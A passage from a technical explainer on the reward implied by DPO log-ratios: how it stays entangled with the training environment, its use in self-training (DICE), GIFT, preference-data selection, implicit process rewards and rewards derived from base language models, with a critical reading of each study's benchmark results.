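A change in the environment causes a similar problem. Suppose a and b are now buttons in a program, and an update makes a open the page that b has always opened. Both buttons now earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy picks each half the time. The stored scores are still 0.194 for a and −0.240 for b, and a policy trained on them chooses a 61% of the time. If pressing a also reduced the reward by 0.3, and a developer subtracted that from its stored score, a would still score higher than b, at −0.106, even though b would now be the better button.

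This happens because each log-ratio includes the change in value, V(s′) − V(s). In the old program, pressing a led to a page with a value of 1.434, and a's score includes that value. The original reward, which was zero for either button, would still have been valid after the update.

Fu, Luo and Levine studied this problem in robotics in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's actions from those of a policy that imitates the expert. In its simplest form, the score inside the classifier converges to the expert's log-probabilities, which are the advantage in this setting. They accept that the advantage is a valid reward but call it "heavily entangled", because its value for each action depends on what was optimal in the training environment.

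Their remedy is to learn the two parts of the score separately. Leaving out the discount factor, the score becomes

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + h(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to capture the reward and h the value. They prove that in deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the reward up to a constant. The proof also requires that the environment's transitions link all its states in a certain way. After training, one keeps g and discards h.

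Fu and colleagues then changed the environments and trained new policies on the learned rewards. In a maze, they moved the opening in a wall from the left to the right. Only the reward with the separate g consistently led the agent to the goal, while the entangled rewards led it along the old, blocked path. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The policy trained on g learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Separating the two parts made the reward transfer much better, though it still fell well short of the true reward.

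DPO makes no such separation, and requiring g to depend only on the state wouldn't help with text. The state is the text so far, which includes the token that was just added, so that token's log-ratio is a function of the state and the rule would exclude nothing. Text also lacks the links between states that the proof requires, because each text has only one possible predecessor.

This matters for models that use tools, but hardly at all for ordinary text generation, where the transitions never change. Suppose an agent learned through DPO to search the web rather than ask the user, because its searches usually found what it needed. If the search tool later stops working, the stored log-ratio will still reward the agent for calling it. An explicit reward model that evaluates the finished result would give the failed attempt a low score.

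### Training on the model's own judgements

Developers have also used the implied reward to continue training the model it came from. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called DICE. A DPO model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the best and worst, as ranked by the implied reward, form a new preference pair. The model then goes through DPO again on these pairs, with its previous version as the reference.

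Optimising the implied reward again changes the policy only because the reference is new, since the policy is already optimal for that reward under the old reference. If the labels followed the implied reward through the Bradley–Terry model and β stayed the same, each round would add the original log-ratio once more. One extra round would be equivalent to training with half the original β, and two would be equivalent to training with a third of it. In the three-answer example, the probability of C would rise from 53% to 80% and then to 93%. In this ideal case, the extra rounds add no new information about what people prefer. DICE pushes the policy even more strongly towards higher-scoring answers, because it always labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner, however small the gap.

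In practice, training can also benefit from new answers that the model generates. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of training on such answers, starting from Zephyr 7B and a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length, Zephyr's win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7% and Llama's from 18.2% to 27.6%. More DPO on the old pairs raised Zephyr's win rate only to 13.4% in the first round, but the win rate fell to 5.0% in the second. Prompting Zephyr to grade its own answers gave 15.4% and then 14.1%. The researchers suspect that much of the gain comes from training on text close to what the model currently writes.

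Without a correction for length, the answers with the highest implied reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a length penalty from the reward, set so that the average difference is close to zero. The table shows the effect on Zephyr after one round. In the last two rows, half of the training data comes from the original preference pairs.

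| Training data | Length-corrected win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Implied reward alone | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| With length penalty | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| With twice that penalty | 14.4% | 876 |
| Implied reward and original pairs | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| With length penalty and original pairs | 19.0% | 1,848 |

Without the length penalty, the implied reward improved on the starting model by only 0.6 points. Most of the gain in this round depended on that penalty, so DICE is evidence for a length-corrected version of the reward. DICE also chose β separately for each method and model by its results on AlpacaEval 2, which makes the absolute scores on that benchmark somewhat optimistic. The improvement on Arena-Hard, from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama, makes this less of a concern. Performance did not keep improving beyond three rounds, as one would expect if the method mainly amplifies what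 the model has already learned.

Chen and colleagues also compared the implied reward with explicit reward models on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implied reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model with the same base and training data, and 65.6% for another trained on far more data. These results seem to conflict with the finding that explicit models usually generalise better, but the test favoured the implied reward. The pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built, so they were the answers that the length-corrected implied reward had placed furthest apart. A reward is more likely to rank a pair correctly when it scores the two answers far apart, and the explicit models had no such advantage. Randomly chosen pairs would have made a fairer test.

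A more recent method, *GIFT* (Wang, 2025), starts from an explicit reward and trains the policy so that its implied reward matches it. The method samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates both rewards for every answer. Within each group, it subtracts the mean from each kind of reward and divides by the standard deviation, then trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two results. The subtraction removes the partition function from the loss, and the division removes β.

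The resulting optimal policies are those of the KL-regularised objective, for any positive β. Wang describes the ratio of the two standard deviations as determining the effective β separately for each prompt. However, the loss is zero for every β, so minimising it doesn't select a particular one. A developer can use the ratio to find which β the policy has ended up with, but that value depends on the course of training.

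In Wang's experiments, Qwen2.5 7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.8% on AlpacaEval with this method and 35.3% with GRPO. The 32B model reached 61.4% and 53.1%. The method's answers were also much longer than GRPO's, averaging 4,291 tokens against 2,203 for the 7B model, so the result depends heavily on the benchmark's length correction. On Arena-Hard with a control for style, the 32B model scored 15.3 with this method and 7.7 with GRPO, but the 7B model scored slightly lower than with GRPO. Because all the information about quality here comes from the explicit reward, the experiments support the log-ratio as a quantity to train but provide little evidence about DPO's reward as a source of judgements.

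### Selecting data for another model

An implied reward can also help train another model without that model maximising it. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a DPO model and its reference model to score a preference dataset. They keep the pairs where the preferred answer's implied reward exceeds the rejected answer's by the least, then train a separate model on them, which may have a different size or architecture. They tested this on four datasets, for DPO and for training explicit reward models. Training on the selected 10% of the data gave better results than training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

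Qi and colleagues explain that pairs with small gaps produce larger gradients in DPO. This is true of the model that supplied the scores, but a new model normally starts with the same weight on every pair. The method must therefore rely on similar pairs being difficult for both models. It also ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects those where the implied reward most strongly favours the answer the annotators rejected. Qi and colleagues thus show that the scores contain transferable information about difficulty, which is a weaker requirement than correctly identifying the better answer.

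### Rewards for the steps of a solution

A long mathematical solution can go wrong in its second line and still receive only one mark at the end. Process reward models avoid this, but people or expensive automated procedures usually have to label the intermediate steps first. The implied reward offers a way around this, because its running total has a definite meaning. If s is an unfinished answer and z stands for the possible ways to finish it, then

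β log(π(s|x)/π_ref(s|x)) = β log Σ_z π_ref(z|s) · exp(r̂(x,sz)/β)

where r̂ is the implied reward of the completed answer. The right-hand side is the soft value of the unfinished answer, based on how the reference would continue it. The score of a step is the change in this total from the beginning of the step to its end.

The equation holds for any pair of language models because probabilities add up to one. The two models are enough to compute step scores, but whether those scores indicate correctness depends on how the whole-answer reward was trained.

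*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applied this idea to mathematics. It defines the reward for a whole solution as a log-ratio, trains it on whether the final answer is right, and then derives a score for each step. Several training losses worked, including relatives of DPO, and cross-entropy offered a particularly good balance between accuracy and development cost. The resulting models outperformed the baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding training problems helped, and adding solutions per problem helped more. The problems had to be relevant to the test, but more varied solutions brought no gain.

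Adding step labels from another dataset, Math-Shepherd, didn't improve the model further. The outcome labels may already have contained most of the useful information in those step labels. But the step labels may instead have been too noisy to help, so the result doesn't prove that the log-ratio identified every faulty step.

A step's score depends on how the reference model would continue, so the score may not suit a stronger model, which might recover from a line of reasoning where the reference model would not. Developers who use the scores to guide a different model assume that the same continuations are difficult for both.

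*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit PRM" for any method that infers step rewards without step labels. These include FreePRM, which trains a reward model on provisional labels derived from the final outcome, and methods in which a model evaluates its own reasoning. Results for these methods don't necessarily apply to rewards computed from log-ratios, even though both are called implicit PRMs.

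### Rewards from ordinary language models

If every language model implies a reward, one might skip the preference data altogether. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a finding that any model trained on next-token prediction contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. The mathematical part of this idea follows from reading the model's logits as action-values, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues do. Taking β = 1 and a uniform reference, the reward for adding token a to text s would be

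r(s,a) = logit(s,a) − V(s′)

where V(s′) is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at the next step, and zero once the answer is finished. Each log-probability is a logit minus V(s), so the rewards of a complete answer add up to

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = log π(y|x) + V(x)

Because V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, this reward ranks answers by their probability under the model, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If the model was trained only on web pages, the highest-scoring answer to a question may be whatever most often follows such a question online, which could be another question. Fine-tuning on good answers should make the ranking more useful, but the theory doesn't quantify the improvement.

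Optimising this reward has the same limits as optimising DPO's. With an entropy bonus of the same strength, the best policy is the original language model. With a weaker bonus, the policy concentrates on answers to which the model already gave high probability. Developers would have to test those answers against human judgements or verified solutions to find out whether they are also better.
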